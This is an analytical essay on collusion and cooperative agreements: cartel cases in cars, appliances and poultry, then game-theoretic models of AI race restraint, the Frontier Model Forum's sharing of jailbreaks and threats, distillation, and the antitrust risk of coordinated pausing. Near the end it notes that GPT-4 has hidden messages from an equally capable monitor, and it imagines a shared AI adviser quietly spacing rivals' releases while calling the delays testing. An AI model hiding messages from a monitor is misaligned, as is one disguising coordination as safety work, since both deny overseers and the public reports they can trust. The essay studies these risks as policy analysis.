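*Colluding against Environmental Regulation* (Alé-Chilet, Chen and colleagues, 2024) estimates the damage from sales, tank sizes and road tests between 2007 and 2018. Diesel cars emitted on average three times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides, and the average tank held 16 litres, 13 fewer than compliance required. At an estimated €42 a litre, the missing capacity saved about €550 a car, and buyers valued the extra boot space at €231. Buyers and carmakers both gained from the collusion, but the added pollution left society €1.57 billion to €5.57 billion worse off.

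A carmaker can fit a small tank without anyone's agreement, but Alé-Chilet and colleagues argue that the companies colluded to reduce the expected penalties for getting caught. One unusually small tank attracts a regulator's attention, and a rival that obeys the rules has good reason to report it. If all the major companies fit small tanks, none stands out or has reason to inform on the others, and a government may hesitate to punish an industry that employs so many voters. The researchers estimate that acting together cut the three companies' expected penalties by at least €69 million to €345 million.

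Those estimates vary widely, partly because they depend on what the companies would have done separately. In one scenario, the whole industry would have complied with the limit. In another, the companies would have broken it anyway, and collusion only made the breach worse.

On the day of the decision, the Commission's competition department sent the companies a letter listing eight kinds of cooperation it saw no reason to pursue. The letter, *Case AT.40178* (2021), separates acceptable from unacceptable cooperation within a single project. The carmakers could develop software for dosing AdBlue together, since each adapted it to its own cars. They could set minimum quality requirements for parts, because each remained free to demand more. They could plan a refill network if they pooled their demand forecasts anonymously, and could agree on a common position on future laws if they didn't use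 the discussions to coordinate their market conduct.

Carmakers can also weaken competition on a public good by limiting what they advertise, without changing the cars themselves. In 2025 the UK's Competition and Markets Authority fined several of them and two trade associations a total of £77.7 million, as it reports in *Anti-competitive conduct in relation to vehicle recycling and advertising of recycling-related features*. Among other things, they had agreed not to tell customers when their cars were more recyclable than the law required, and a company has less reason to make an improvement it can't advertise.

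### Washing machines that used less electricity

In 1997, nearly all washing machine makers and importers in Europe agreed to stop selling their least efficient models. Their trade association, CECED, submitted the agreement to the European Commission, which exempted it from the ban on anticompetitive agreements in a decision dated January 1999 and announced in 2000. The companies dropped the worst classes on the EU's A-to-G energy label in two steps, the second at the end of 1999, with exceptions for some small and slow-spinning machines. According to CECED's text of the commitment, they also aimed for an average of 0.24 kilowatt-hours per kilogram of laundry in 2000 and reported their figures to an independent notary.

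The agreement restricted competition, because the discontinued machines were often the cheapest. But the Commission calculated that buyers of better machines would recover the extra cost through lower electricity bills within 9 to 40 months. It also put a value on the pollution that power stations would no longer emit, and estimated that the benefits to society were more than seven times the increase in purchase costs. In its view, those wider benefits would have been enough even if buyers had saved nothing.

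Washing machines became much more efficient, but the agreement was not the only cause. The EU had introduced the energy label in 1995, according to the European Commission's *Washing Machines*, so shoppers could already see which machines used less power. In 2001 the Commission cleared similar agreements on dishwashers and water heaters, and in 2010 it introduced binding efficiency rules for washing machines.

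### The Chicken of Tomorrow

In 2013 Dutch poultry producers and supermarkets made a plan, called the Chicken of Tomorrow, to replace ordinary chicken meat with meat from slower-growing birds that had somewhat better lives. The Dutch competition authority, ACM, objected in January 2015 because shoppers would no longer have been able to buy the cheaper meat.

ACM asked whether shoppers would find the improvement worth its price. Economists surveyed shoppers and inferred from their choices that they would pay about €0.82 more per kilogram for the better treatment of animals and the environment, while the scheme would cost them about €1.46. ACM's *Industry-wide arrangements for the so-called Chicken of Tomorrow restrict competition* explains that shoppers were willing to pay for animal welfare, but not for these particular measures.

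The chickens' suffering counted in this test only as much as shoppers would pay to prevent it. A survey can also miss a change in social norms. Some people who wouldn't pay extra while everyone around them bought cheap chicken might come to value higher-welfare chicken once it was normal.

After ACM refused the agreement, supermarkets and producers started their own welfare schemes. ACM's *Dutch supermarkets offer chicken meat that is more sustainable* reports that virtually all the chicken supermarkets later sold came from animals kept in better conditions than the agreement had aimed for. This is good evidence that rivals can sometimes raise standards without coordinating, but it doesn't prove that the refusal caused the improvement, because campaigners were pressing supermarkets to change throughout those years. The study also left out restaurants and exports, and ACM was assessing the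 results of its own decision.

### Whose benefits count in the European Union

The washing-machine decision counted benefits to everyone, while the chicken decision counted only what buyers would pay for. In June 2023 the European Commission adopted guidelines on sustainability agreements that fall somewhere between the two. Kluwer Competition Law Blog's *The new EU horizontal cooperation antitrust rules* (2023) lists three kinds of benefit that companies can use to justify a restriction:

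- Use value is what buyers get from the product itself, such as a lower electricity bill.
- Non-use value is what buyers will pay for the good the product does to others, as with the chickens.
- Collective benefits go to a wider part of society whether or not buyers care about them.

According to Stibbe's *Solace for companies seeking guidance on sustainability agreements*, collective benefits count only if the people who receive them substantially overlap with the buyers who bear the cost, and those buyers must be fully compensated. Drivers who pay more for cleaner fuel also breathe the cleaner air, so that benefit can count. The benefit to people living near cotton farms that use less water and fertiliser usually can't, because most of the European shoppers who pay more for the cotton live far away.

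In the earlier market example, an agreement to carry out the $10 safety test would cost buyers $750 a day and save outsiders $2,400, a net gain to society of $1,650. Leaving aside what buyers would pay to protect others, the agreement passes under the guidelines only if at least $750 of that saving, or about 31 percent, goes to people who also buy the product. If buyers receive only a tenth of it, the agreement fails even though society would gain.

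British and Dutch authorities are more willing to count benefits to society as a whole. Colangelo (2024) describes the Commission as having cautiously confirmed its traditional stance while taking a broader view of benefits. Without this caution, companies could justify almost any price increase by pointing to a large and distant benefit.

The guidelines are more lenient toward shared standards. A standard that meets six conditions is unlikely to lead to an investigation. Lawyers call this a "soft" safe harbour because it is not a guarantee. The conditions include developing the standard openly and leaving companies free to adopt a stricter one.

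### Carmakers that sided with California

In July 2019 Ford, Honda, Volkswagen and BMW accepted emission limits proposed by California. These were stricter than the Trump administration's plan to freeze national standards at 2021 levels through 2026, as The Truth About Cars' *Gas War* (2020) recounts. Within weeks the Justice Department began examining whether the four companies had broken antitrust law. It closed the inquiry in February 2020, and California's governor, Gavin Newsom, called the outcome a loss for the president's "weaponization of federal agencies".

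The U.S. Department of Justice (2020) explained its investigation of the four carmakers in a letter to Senator Sheldon Whitehouse. The announcement had looked like an agreement among the carmakers because it had all four signatures in one block and used the words "we all agree". Investigators found that each company had agreed only with California. The department added that if the companies had agreed with each other, the deal could have violated antitrust law whatever its subject, and California's involvement would not by itself have protected them.

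Legally, it mattered that each company had made its commitment to a public authority and none had made one to a competitor, even though the limits would have been the same either way. The deal required emissions to fall by about 3.7 percent a year, compared with 1.5 percent under the final federal rule. Its effect on pollution is harder to judge because a new administration tightened the federal standards from the 2023 model year.

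### Floors and ceilings

| Case | Floor or ceiling | What the authority did | What happened to the public good |
|---|---|---|---|
| US smog devices | Alleged ceiling | Settled without an admission | Probably some delay |
| German diesel cars | Ceiling | Fined two companies | More pollution, on one estimate |
| Washing machines | Floor | Allowed the agreement | Efficiency rose, partly for other reasons |
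| Dutch chicken | Floor | Refused the agreement | Supermarkets exceeded the floor anyway |
| California emissions | Floor | Found no agreement among rivals | Stricter limits, effect uncertain |

Both ceilings are hard to defend, since a company that wants to do better doesn't need an agreement to stop it. Floors fared better, but the chicken case shows that a floor can cost buyers more than authorities think it is worth, and that it may be unnecessary. A low floor can also slow progress if companies treat it as a target, or if legislators decide because of it that they no longer need to act. These are only five cases, three of them about cars, and they exclude secret ceilings that nobody discovered and modest floors that nobody challenged.

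Whether an agreement sets a floor or a ceiling depends on what one measures. The washing-machine makers set a floor on efficiency by removing the cheapest machines from the shops. The German carmakers timed refills to coincide with a car's annual service, so they could have described the agreed range as a minimum standard of convenience for drivers. BMW says its tanks were larger than the agreed size, which a true ceiling would have prevented. The American patent agreement set neither a floor nor a ceiling, because it left every company free to invent a better device but took away much of the reward for doing so. If AI developers agreed to test new models for six months before releasing them, they would set a floor on testing and a ceiling on how quickly anyone could get a better model.

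## Could AI advice lead rival developers to coordinate on safety?

Many of the pricing programs in the simulations stopped competing without instructions to cooperate. If AI developers asked AI systems how fast to build and how much to spend on safety, the advice might similarly lead them to mutual restraint. The payoffs of 16, 10, 4 and 2 can describe both booksellers and developers, so in theory the same strategies could sustain restraint in both cases. But the pricing programs had several advantages that developers mostly lack.

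### How an AI race differs from a pricing game

| | Simulated pricing | AI development |
|---|---|---|
| Number of rounds | Hundreds of thousands | A few major releases a year |
| What rivals can see | Last period's prices | Released models, but little of the safety work behind them |
| Time needed to respond | One period | Often months |
| Gain from defecting once | About 10% more profit for one period | Possibly a lasting lead |
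| Cost of a mistake | A short price war | Possibly a disaster that nobody can undo |

Q-learning programs learned through trial and error that price cuts were unprofitable. A developer cannot learn about disasters that way, so an AI adviser would have to reason about the consequences in advance, as language models did when they wrote plans to avoid price wars.

Hidden conduct is also a bigger problem in AI development. Calvano and colleagues' programs still colluded when they couldn't see each other's output, though the market price fell whenever a rival produced too much, which gave them a clue. But a developer that skimps on testing may release a model that looks no different from a careful developer's. Askell and colleagues add that there may be no clear line between keeping a safety agreement and breaking it, since companies can invest different amounts in safety. Some may invest too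 little because they misjudge the risk.

### What a good adviser would recommend

Suppose a developer asks an AI adviser whether to hold back on a single release, and the adviser estimates the chance that the rival will hold back as p. With the usual payoffs, holding back earns an average of 10p + 2(1 − p), or 2 + 8p, while defecting earns 16p + 4(1 − p), or 4 + 12p. Defecting earns more for every p, so an adviser that considers only its client's payoff recommends it even if the rival is certain to hold back.

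Askell and colleagues use this kind of comparison to derive their five conditions for cooperation. In this table, trust alone doesn't help, because raising p never makes holding back the better choice. Trust matters if fines or legal liability cut the payoff for defecting alone from 16 to 9, because holding back is then better when p is at least two thirds. If the payoff for holding back alone also rises from 2 to 3, that threshold falls to one half.

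Even then, good advice to each developer can produce a bad result for both. Suppose p must be at least two thirds for an adviser to recommend holding back. If both advisers put p at 80 percent, they recommend holding back and each client earns 10. If both put it at 50 percent, they recommend defecting and each client earns 4. Neither client could have done better by ignoring that advice, since holding back alone would have earned it 2.

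The same problem arises in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, where Fudenberg and Koh let two firms adjust their speed continuously. In one example, two firms that start level and keep pace with safety research each earn 0.40 per unit of initial profit, while two that race each earn about 0.345. But a leader that slows down until its rival catches up, and then races again, earns only 0.340 if the rival races throughout. An adviser that expects the rival to race is therefore right to recommend racing, even though each firm would earn 16 percent more if both slowed down.

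One developer's restraint may also do little for the public. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, models three labs in a scenario where racing carries a 75 percent chance of catastrophe. If one lab slows to the pace that would be best for all three, the others cut the share of computing power they devote to making models more capable only from 50 to 35 percent. The chance of catastrophe falls to 57 percent, compared with 6 percent if all three labs slow to that pace. These figures are illustrative, not forecasts. The labs' payoffs in the model leave out losses to everyone else, as would the calculations of an AI adviser that served only its client.

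Askell and colleagues suggest four ways to make cooperation more likely: correcting mistaken beliefs about rivals and risks, working together on shared research problems, opening development to more oversight, and rewarding companies that meet safety standards. An AI adviser could help with the first by showing its client that a rival has more to lose from a race than the client thought. The other three require developers or governments to change the situation. Appeals for restraint don't change it, which may be why, as Felstead notes, no lab paused when tens of thousands of people signed an open letter in 2023 calling for a six-month halt.

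If developers can check on each other over many rounds, an adviser can recommend holding back for as long as the rival does, which is roughly what Anthropic has said it would expect to do. Whether that advice is sound depends on how quickly each developer would notice that the other had stopped holding back.

### How long cheating stays hidden

Let each period be a month, and suppose a developer needs L months to discover that its rival has defected. The defector earns 16 a month until then and 4 a month afterwards. In total, defecting is worth

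16(1 − δ^L) / (1 − δ) + 4δ^L / (1 − δ)

while holding back is worth 10 / (1 − δ). Multiplying both by (1 − δ) shows that holding back pays when 10 ≥ 16 − 12δ^L, or

δ^L ≥ 0.5

| Months to discover cheating | Lowest δ that sustains restraint | Highest monthly chance that the race ends |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.500 | 50% |
| 3 | 0.794 | 21% |
| 6 | 0.891 | 11% |
| 12 | 0.944 | 5.6% |
| 24 | 0.972 | 2.8% |

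The last column ignores interest, so δ is the chance that the race continues for another month. Under the formula, restraint then holds only if there is at least an even chance that the race will still be going when the rival finds out. If developers also value money 1 percent less for each month they wait, and the race has a 5 percent chance of ending each month, δ is 0.99 × 0.95, or about 0.94. Restraint then holds if detection takes 11 months, but not if it takes 12.

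A developer that expects AI to transform the economy within two years may have little reason to fear retaliation that takes a year to arrive. Askell and colleagues similarly argue that very rapid progress makes a race more like a game played once.

The formula assumes that a defector loses its advantage once its rival responds. A year's head start in AI might be worth more than that. If the defector earns v a month after discovery, the condition becomes

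δ^L ≥ 6 / (16 − v)

With v at 7 and a 12-month delay, δ must be at least 0.967. With v at 10, no amount of patience is enough, because a developer that defects and gets caught still earns as much as it would have by cooperating. Retaliation works against a bookseller because charging a low price yesterday gives the bookseller no advantage today.

Fudenberg and Koh include such a head start in a version of their model where rivals see a new AI system only when its developer releases it. While a cheating firm races in secret, the other advances only as fast as safety research does. If that is half the speed of an all-out race, a year of secret racing produces a lead worth six months of full-speed work. When the risk of disaster is intermediate, restraint lasts only if the delay before rivals see a new system is short enough, but when the risk is high enough, firms hold back however long the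 delay. Fudenberg and Koh suggest shortening the delay by placing outside evaluators inside the companies, where they could observe unreleased models.

A delay in detecting violations that is acceptable at the start of a pause may become too long later. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models two countries that have agreed to pause while their computing power keeps doubling every six months. With more computing power, either country could gain ground faster by secretly resuming work. The country that is behind would need 12 months to catch up at the start of the pause, but less than 6 after two years. In the main example, the agreement is worth keeping for about 19 months. Halving the cost of monitoring extends that to about 32 months, and doubling the cost prevents the agreement altogether. The exact durations depend on the assumed payoffs.

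### Why knowing more can raise the risk

Even if faster detection helps rivals cooperate, knowing more about each other can make a race between them more dangerous. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) reaches this conclusion from a model in which several teams compete to build the first powerful AI.

Each team has a capability, c, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level, s, between 0 and 1. The team with the highest c − s wins, so precautions slow a team down. The winner's AI succeeds with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e measures enmity. A team doesn't care who wins if e is 0, and considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster if e is 1.

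Suppose two teams have an enmity of 1, capability ranges from 0 to 2, and neither team knows its own capability or its rival's. A team that lowers its safety from 1 to 0.9 raises its chance of winning by 5 percentage points, but adds a 10 percent risk of disaster in the half of cases where it would have won anyway. The gain and the loss cancel out, so neither team has a reason to cut precautions.

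Now let both teams see both capabilities. If the leader is ahead by 0.3, it can afford a safety level of only 0.3, because with any more its rival could win by dropping all precautions. The chance of disaster is then 70 percent. The formulas of Armstrong and colleagues give these chances of disaster, averaged over all possible capabilities:

| Teams | Enmity | Highest capability (μ) | Teams know nothing | Each knows its own capability | All know everyone's |
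|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 2 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 5 | 1 | 2 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 50% | 78% | 67% |

Ignorance is safest in every row. Sharing information usually makes things worse, but in the last row, where enmity is low and capability matters little compared with risk-taking, telling everyone is safer than letting each team know only about itself. Lower enmity always helps in this model. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) cites the model in arguing that developers who work together on safety would become less hostile and take fewer risks.

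The model does not show that monitoring is harmful, because its teams choose their safety level only once and cannot reward or punish a rival later. They can use information only to judge how much risk they must take to win. In a repeated race, the same information could also expose cheating. Ideally, an inspection would reveal whether a developer had run the promised tests without revealing how close it was to a better model. This is possible for an agreement about testing, but an agreement to develop more slowly is hard to check without measuring progress. Armstrong and colleagues also warn that secrecy can undermine the trust an agreement needs.

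Even information about compliance can backfire. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) studies two firms that can each stop development permanently, but learn that the other has stopped only after a delay. If the delay is too long, both firms may race until disaster strikes. A shorter delay tempts each firm to stop second, because it can keep developing until it has proof that its rival has stopped.

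The outcome then depends on how much each firm trusts its rival to stop. If each thinks the other is likely to be the kind that never stops, both race. At intermediate levels of trust, it can be stable for both to race or for both to stop immediately. Faster detection can at first make immediate stopping unstable, because firms lose less by waiting for proof. Immediate stopping may become stable again only once detection is very fast. An AI adviser told of a slightly better monitoring system might therefore recommend waiting.

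### Language models in a race game

To test how language models behave in such races, Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Are More Diverse*, had models play the race game from *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*. In each round, a player moves forward 1 step by choosing the safe option or 1.5 by choosing the unsafe one. From the fifth round on, the race has a 20 percent chance of ending after each round. When the race ends, the leader wins a prize of 100, which tied players split. Only winners can suffer a setback that wipes out their earnings, and the risk grows with the share of their choices that were unsafe.

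The prize makes even a little cheating valuable. Suppose two players choose safe for eight rounds, and one chooses unsafe in the ninth, which turns out to be the last. Even in the most dangerous version of the game, that player earns about 99 on average instead of 59, and its rival gets less than 9. The only protection against this is that neither player knows which round will be the last.

| Player | Unsafe choices in the first five rounds |
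|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 17% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 22% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 33% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 54% |
| People | 56% |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 73% |
| Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite | 83% |

The models also differed in what influenced their choices. In the experiment with people, players were more likely to choose the unsafe option after their opponent did, or when they had fallen behind. The opponent's last move best predicted Claude Sonnet 5's choices, while GPT-5-nano's depended most on the gap between the players. Matching a rival's restraint requires tracking the rival's moves, so some models may be much better suited to it than others.

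The instructions also affected the model's choices. In races with three to five players, GPT-5-nano chose the unsafe option 20 percent of the time when it was leading or tied for the lead. That fell to 6 percent when Pham and colleagues described the company's executive as cautious, and rose to 63 percent when they described the executive as willing to take risks. Whoever writes an adviser's instructions could therefore determine much of its advice. Wording about profit and sales had a similar effect in Fish and colleagues' pricing experiments.

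It is less clear how well the models understood the game. Pham and colleagues examined one small model, Qwen2.5-7B, in detail and found that it recalled the rules correctly 97 percent of the time but worked out expected payoffs correctly only 17 percent of the time. Larger models may do much better, but a low rate of unsafe choices does not by itself show that a model reasoned its way to cooperation. The players also could not negotiate or inspect each other, so the experiment provides little evidence about how models would behave under an agreement they could check.

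### One adviser for several rivals

Developers might find restraint easier if they consulted the same adviser. Suppose two developers ask copies of one model about the same decision, both follow its advice, and the copies give the same advice with probability q. With the original payoffs, a recommendation to hold back earns a client 10q + 2(1 − q) on average, while a recommendation to defect earns it 4q + 16(1 − q). Holding back earns more when q is above 0.7. An adviser that uses this calculation could recommend restraint even for a single release.

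That reasoning is fragile, because a developer that expects its rival to follow the advice would earn 16 by doing the opposite. Frontier developers would also probably consult their own models before a competitor's. If the method did work, it would work for prices too. Two booksellers who asked copies of one model what to charge could both be told $25, without exchanging a message.

A shared adviser is more dangerous to competition if it has its clients' confidential information. To advise on how long to test a model, it may need to know the planned release date, what the model can do and how much revenue a delay would cost. An adviser with those facts from two rivals could space out their releases so that neither had to cut prices, and describe both delays as extra testing. It could become the hub of a hub-and-spoke conspiracy if the developers knew it was coordinating them and went along.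 Keeping each client's data separate would remove the most obvious channel for coordination, much as the RealPage settlement restricts the use of rivals' private rent data. Identical copies of the adviser could still reach the same conclusion independently.

AI could also make narrow agreements easier to negotiate and enforce. A developer that refuses to let a competitor's engineers read its records might still accept a program that checks them in a sealed system and reports only whether the company ran the agreed tests. Models could search a draft agreement for loopholes. Felstead describes an arrangement in which each developer signs a separate contract with the same auditor, which tests models and triggers pauses. If AI made this auditing much cheaper, Gan's results suggest that agreements could last considerably longer.

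Checking compliance requires less information about prices and plans than giving strategic advice does, so separating the two tasks would reduce the risk of price fixing. But the developers would still have to trust the checking model, which one of them may have built. GPT-4 has hidden messages from an equally capable monitor, which shows that developers cannot always rely on one AI system to catch another.

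A narrow agreement may also fail to slow the race. On September 29, 2026, Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which commits them to internal controls, outside audits and board oversight. Gan points out that it is voluntary, carries no penalties and sets no limit on how fast they develop AI. In the three-lab model, making every lab use 25 percent of its computing power for safety instead of 5 percent lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 54 percent. The labs undo part of the benefit by raising the share they use for faster development from 50 to 75 percent, which leaves none for serving customers. If they also agreed on a common pace, the chance would fall to about 4 percent, but agreeing on pace is much closer to restricting output than agreeing on testing is.

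## Which safety agreements among AI developers does antitrust law obstruct?

US antitrust law has no general exception for safety, but much joint safety work doesn't restrict what anyone can sell. The legal risk is lowest when AI developers exchange warnings, higher when they act together against a threat, and highest when they agree to delay their own products. By December 2026 the leading developers were exchanging warnings through a shared organisation, but none had announced a binding agreement with rivals to delay models. Antitrust law only partly explains their reluctance to do so.

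### Sharing warnings about flaws

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum, an industry nonprofit, in July 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined later. In March 2025 all of its members signed an agreement to exchange information about risks. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* lists three kinds of information that it covers:

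- flaws in models, such as jailbreaks, which are prompts that make a model ignore its restrictions
- threats, such as signs that someone is trying to steal a model or tamper with it
- dangerous capabilities, such as helping people build biological weapons or carry out cyberattacks

The Forum spent about a year working out the scope and the legal protections with its members' experts and lawyers. It had already tried simpler approaches, such as helping to alert researchers at the other companies when Anthropic published several jailbreaks.

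In February 2026 the Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update* reported that members had shared all three kinds of information, including collections of jailbreaks. They had also used the agreement to develop guidance and test data for prompts that have both legitimate and dangerous uses in biology and cybersecurity. The update doesn't include the number of warnings or an example of a flaw that a developer fixed because of one, so it is better evidence that rivals can share warnings than that sharing them prevents harm.

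This agreement carries little antitrust risk because it leaves every member free to choose its own prices, research and release dates. Warnings about dangerous capabilities are the most sensitive of the three kinds, because they can show how advanced an unreleased model is. Felstead, a legal researcher who writes on antitrust and AI safety, warns that sharing projected release dates or pricing plans could weaken competition even without an agreement between the companies.

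Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* points out that neither SpaceXAI nor any start-up belongs to the Forum. These companies may therefore hear about a flaw later than their largest competitors. The Forum plans to try sharing information with non-members, starting with other frontier developers.

### Testing each other's models

In 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic ran their internal safety tests on each other's public models and published the results. Because the models were already public, the tests could not catch problems before release. Testing unreleased models would be more useful, but it could show a rival what a model can do and roughly when to expect it. An outside evaluator could reduce that risk by testing both companies' models and giving each company only its own results.

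Felstead thinks joint testing, sharing incident reports and building models together for safety research are unlikely to raise serious antitrust concerns. In a lawsuit, a court would probably apply the rule of reason and find most of this work lawful. Better tests can even help competition by helping customers identify and choose safer models.

However, a safety purpose does not protect other terms that the companies add. Felstead gives the example of two developers that agree on a minimum price for their safest models, or promise not to undercut each other, so that both can afford safety research. That would be price fixing. Two developers might also avoid duplicating work by having one sell to businesses and the other to consumers, which would be market division. Both practices are illegal per se, even if the companies spend the money well.

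### Acting together against distillation

Developers face a harder legal question when they want to respond to a threat together. One such threat is distillation, which Toner (2026) described to the Senate Judiciary Committee as using the outputs of a more advanced AI model, the "teacher", to improve a less advanced one, the "student". The technique has many legitimate uses, but US developers object to companies, mainly in China, that use deceptive accounts to collect answers from American models and train their own models on those answers. Chris Meserole, executive director of the Frontier Model Forum, told a House subcommittee that the student acquires the teacher's abilities but not its safeguards (Meserole, 2026).

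A single developer may see only part of a distillation campaign. If someone splits 300,000 prompts evenly among three developers' models, using thousands of accounts, each developer sees 100,000 prompts and may not notice that they are connected. Just Security lists information that the companies could compare, such as where the traffic comes from and how the accounts behave. They could also compare hashed prompts, which are codes that show whether two companies received the same prompt without revealing it.

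Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026) reported in April that the three companies had begun sharing information through the Forum to detect distillation. Meserole testified that members had taken "a fairly conservative approach under antitrust law" even to discussing how to identify distillation, and had "not had a conversation about how to counter it" because of antitrust concerns.

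This is the most direct evidence that antitrust law has limited safety cooperation, because it comes from the person who runs the talks. A Just Security article that quotes the testimony makes a stronger claim, that US companies are not collaborating to stop distillation. That is hard to reconcile with Bloomberg's report, and the article's writers had developed their own proposal for legal protection. In his milder written testimony, Meserole asks for clear guidance on what security information companies may share under antitrust and export control law, and adds in a footnote that guidance on distillation would be especially valuable.

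The companies' lawyers have a reason to treat detecting distillation differently from countering it. Companies detect it by exchanging facts about suspicious accounts, but to counter it they might jointly refuse to serve certain customers, or offer their newest models only to trusted partners at first. If three developers have comparable models and only two restrict access, a distiller can use the third developer's model. The restriction works only if all three join, and an agreement by all three to limit who can buy their best models looks like an output restriction.

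Such an agreement would also be profitable for the developers even if distillation endangered nobody. Chinese developers release many of their models for anyone to download, and a cheap copy of an American model takes customers from the original. Meserole estimates that the American lead has shrunk from between 12 and 18 months to between four and six. The American developers' wish to stop distillation is therefore weak evidence that distilled models are dangerous, though the developers may be right about the danger.

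### A pause that begins with a failed test

In *Racing to Ruin* and similar models, firms simply choose to stop. The most detailed practical plan for doing so together comes from Alaga and Schuett, in *Coordinated pausing* (2023). Their coordinated pause has five steps:

1. Evaluators test frontier models for dangerous capabilities, such as developing new biological weapons.
2. When a model fails, its developer stops training and releasing that model and similar ones.
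3. Other developers learn of the failure and pause their own similar models.
4. The developer contains the failed model, finds out why it failed and adds safeguards.
5. Developers resume work only once they have reached a safety threshold.

During a pause, developers would also withhold related research and restrict access to similar models that customers already use. Alaga and Schuett leave open how dangerous a model must be to fail and which models count as similar. Those definitions largely determine how much competition the scheme removes. It might delay one kind of model for a few weeks if they are narrow, or could halt nearly all frontier development if they are broad.

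They describe four versions of the scheme, and Felstead finds that the antitrust risk depends on what commits the developers to pause.

| Version | What commits developers to pause | Who decides when work resumes | Antitrust risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary pausing | Public pressure | Each developer | Low |
| Pausing agreement | A contract among developers | The developers together | High |
| Mutual auditor | Each developer's contract with one auditor | The auditor | Uncertain |
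| Pausing requirement | A law or regulation | A regulator | None for obeying the law |

A developer that decides on its own to pause has made no agreement, so Section 1 does not apply. But Alaga and Schuett would prefer any of the other versions. Nobody checks whether developers keep to a voluntary pause, and a developer that tests its own models can choose tests they will pass. A single company that does not pause may also be enough to cause severe harm.

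Under a pausing agreement, developers agree by contract to have a third party test their models, to tell each other about failures, and to pause when any model fails. A developer that breaks the contract pays a penalty. Suppose one developer's model fails and a second developer must shelve a similar model it was about to sell. The second developer gives up those sales because of its promise to a competitor, so the agreement limits output, and a court could condemn it without considering the danger the models pose.

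The mutual auditor version replaces this contract with separate ones. Each developer lets the same auditor test its models, and promises to pause if the auditor reports that any developer's model has failed. Alaga and Schuett expected that separate contracts with a third party would avoid the antitrust problem, though they noted they were not antitrust experts. Felstead is less optimistic, because one company's failed test still stops another company's product.

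*Interstate Circuit* supports Felstead's caution, because developers would know that their rivals had signed the same clause, much as the film distributors knew about each other's letters. Still, using the auditor gives them a better argument than a direct contract would. If an independent auditor applies fixed tests without discretion, the companies cannot easily use the scheme to time their releases. They could otherwise be tempted to, because a developer that has fallen behind might want to trigger a pause to catch up, as Alaga and Schuett observe.

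If a law requires the pause, the antitrust problem largely disappears, since obeying a legal duty is not a conspiracy.

### The terms that prove the agreement

Subscribers who challenged a written pause could easily allege an agreement, unlike the customers in *Twombly*. Felstead points out that the terms that make a pause work also establish the agreement's existence and content. A commitment to stop shows that each company gave up its freedom to decide. A duty to report failed tests shows that the companies communicated, and penalties show that they meant to bind each other.

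Developers could lower their legal risk by leaving these terms out, because a vague understanding leaves little evidence for a court. But they would also have little evidence of whether their rivals had really stopped, so cheating could stay hidden for longer and the pause would be less likely to last.

### Why safety may fail as a defence

Two Supreme Court decisions make it risky to rely on safety as a justification. In *NCAA v. Board of Regents* (1984), the NCAA, which runs American college sports, had limited how many football games colleges could show on television. The Court said that judges ordinarily condemn limits on output per se. It applied the rule of reason to the NCAA instead, because sports teams have to agree on some things, such as the number of players on a field, to have any games to sell. It still struck the limits down.

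AI developers could ask for the same exception, and Felstead suggests that a court might be more willing to grant it to a scheme with an independent auditor. But the comparison is strained, because college football cannot exist without shared rules, whereas AI companies already sell models without agreeing when to stop developing them. They would have to argue that the relevant product is an adequately tested model, and that competition prevents any of them from offering one. Courts also sometimes decline to apply the per se rule to kinds of agreement they have little experience with, and they have little experience with this kind.

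Even if a court agreed to hear the developers' reasons, they would face the precedent of *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978). The society defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that engineers who bid low to win work would cut corners and endanger the public with unsafe buildings. The Supreme Court called this "nothing less than a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". In the Court's view, Congress had already decided that competition was good for the public, and a defendant could not ask a judge to decide otherwise for one industry.

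Like the engineers, supporters of a coordinated pause usually argue that competition makes companies cut corners and endangers the public. A court could distinguish the two cases because the engineers' ban applied to simple projects as well as dangerous ones, while a pause could apply only to models that fail a test. The AI disasters that developers describe would also threaten far more people than an unsafe building does. Felstead thinks a court might treat a monitored pause of this kind more charitably because the risks are catastrophic and fall mostly on people who are not the developers' customers. But the Court's reasoning in 1978 did not depend on how large the danger was, so a developer would be asking judges to create an exception.

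Suppose a six-month pause makes a $20 monthly subscription worth $2 a month less to each of 10 million subscribers. Together they would lose $120 million, and if the companies lost an antitrust suit over the pause, they would owe three times that, or $360 million. A promise by the Justice Department not to sue would not remove this risk, because subscribers and state attorneys general can bring their own cases.

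### Offers to stop

Two leading developers have published statements about when they might stop competing. OpenAI's charter includes a promise, known as the Assist Clause, to "stop competing with and start assisting" a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that comes close to building artificial general intelligence before OpenAI does. A typical trigger might be a better-than-even chance that the project succeeds within two years.

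If OpenAI merely stopped competing, it would be acting alone. But Felstead notes that it could hardly assist another company without that company's consent, and OpenAI's charter says it would work out the details in case-by-case agreements. Those agreements could remove one of the few companies able to compete at the frontier. The legal risk is hypothetical for now, because the charter does not specify which projects qualify or how to estimate their chance of success.

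Anthropic made a broader offer in June 2026, when it said it would expect to slow down or pause if other frontier developers verifiably did the same. It said several well-resourced developers in more than one country would have to stop under the same conditions. Philstar (2026) reports that this meant the United States and China most of all. The developers would also have to agree on what triggers a pause, what ends it and who resolves disputes.

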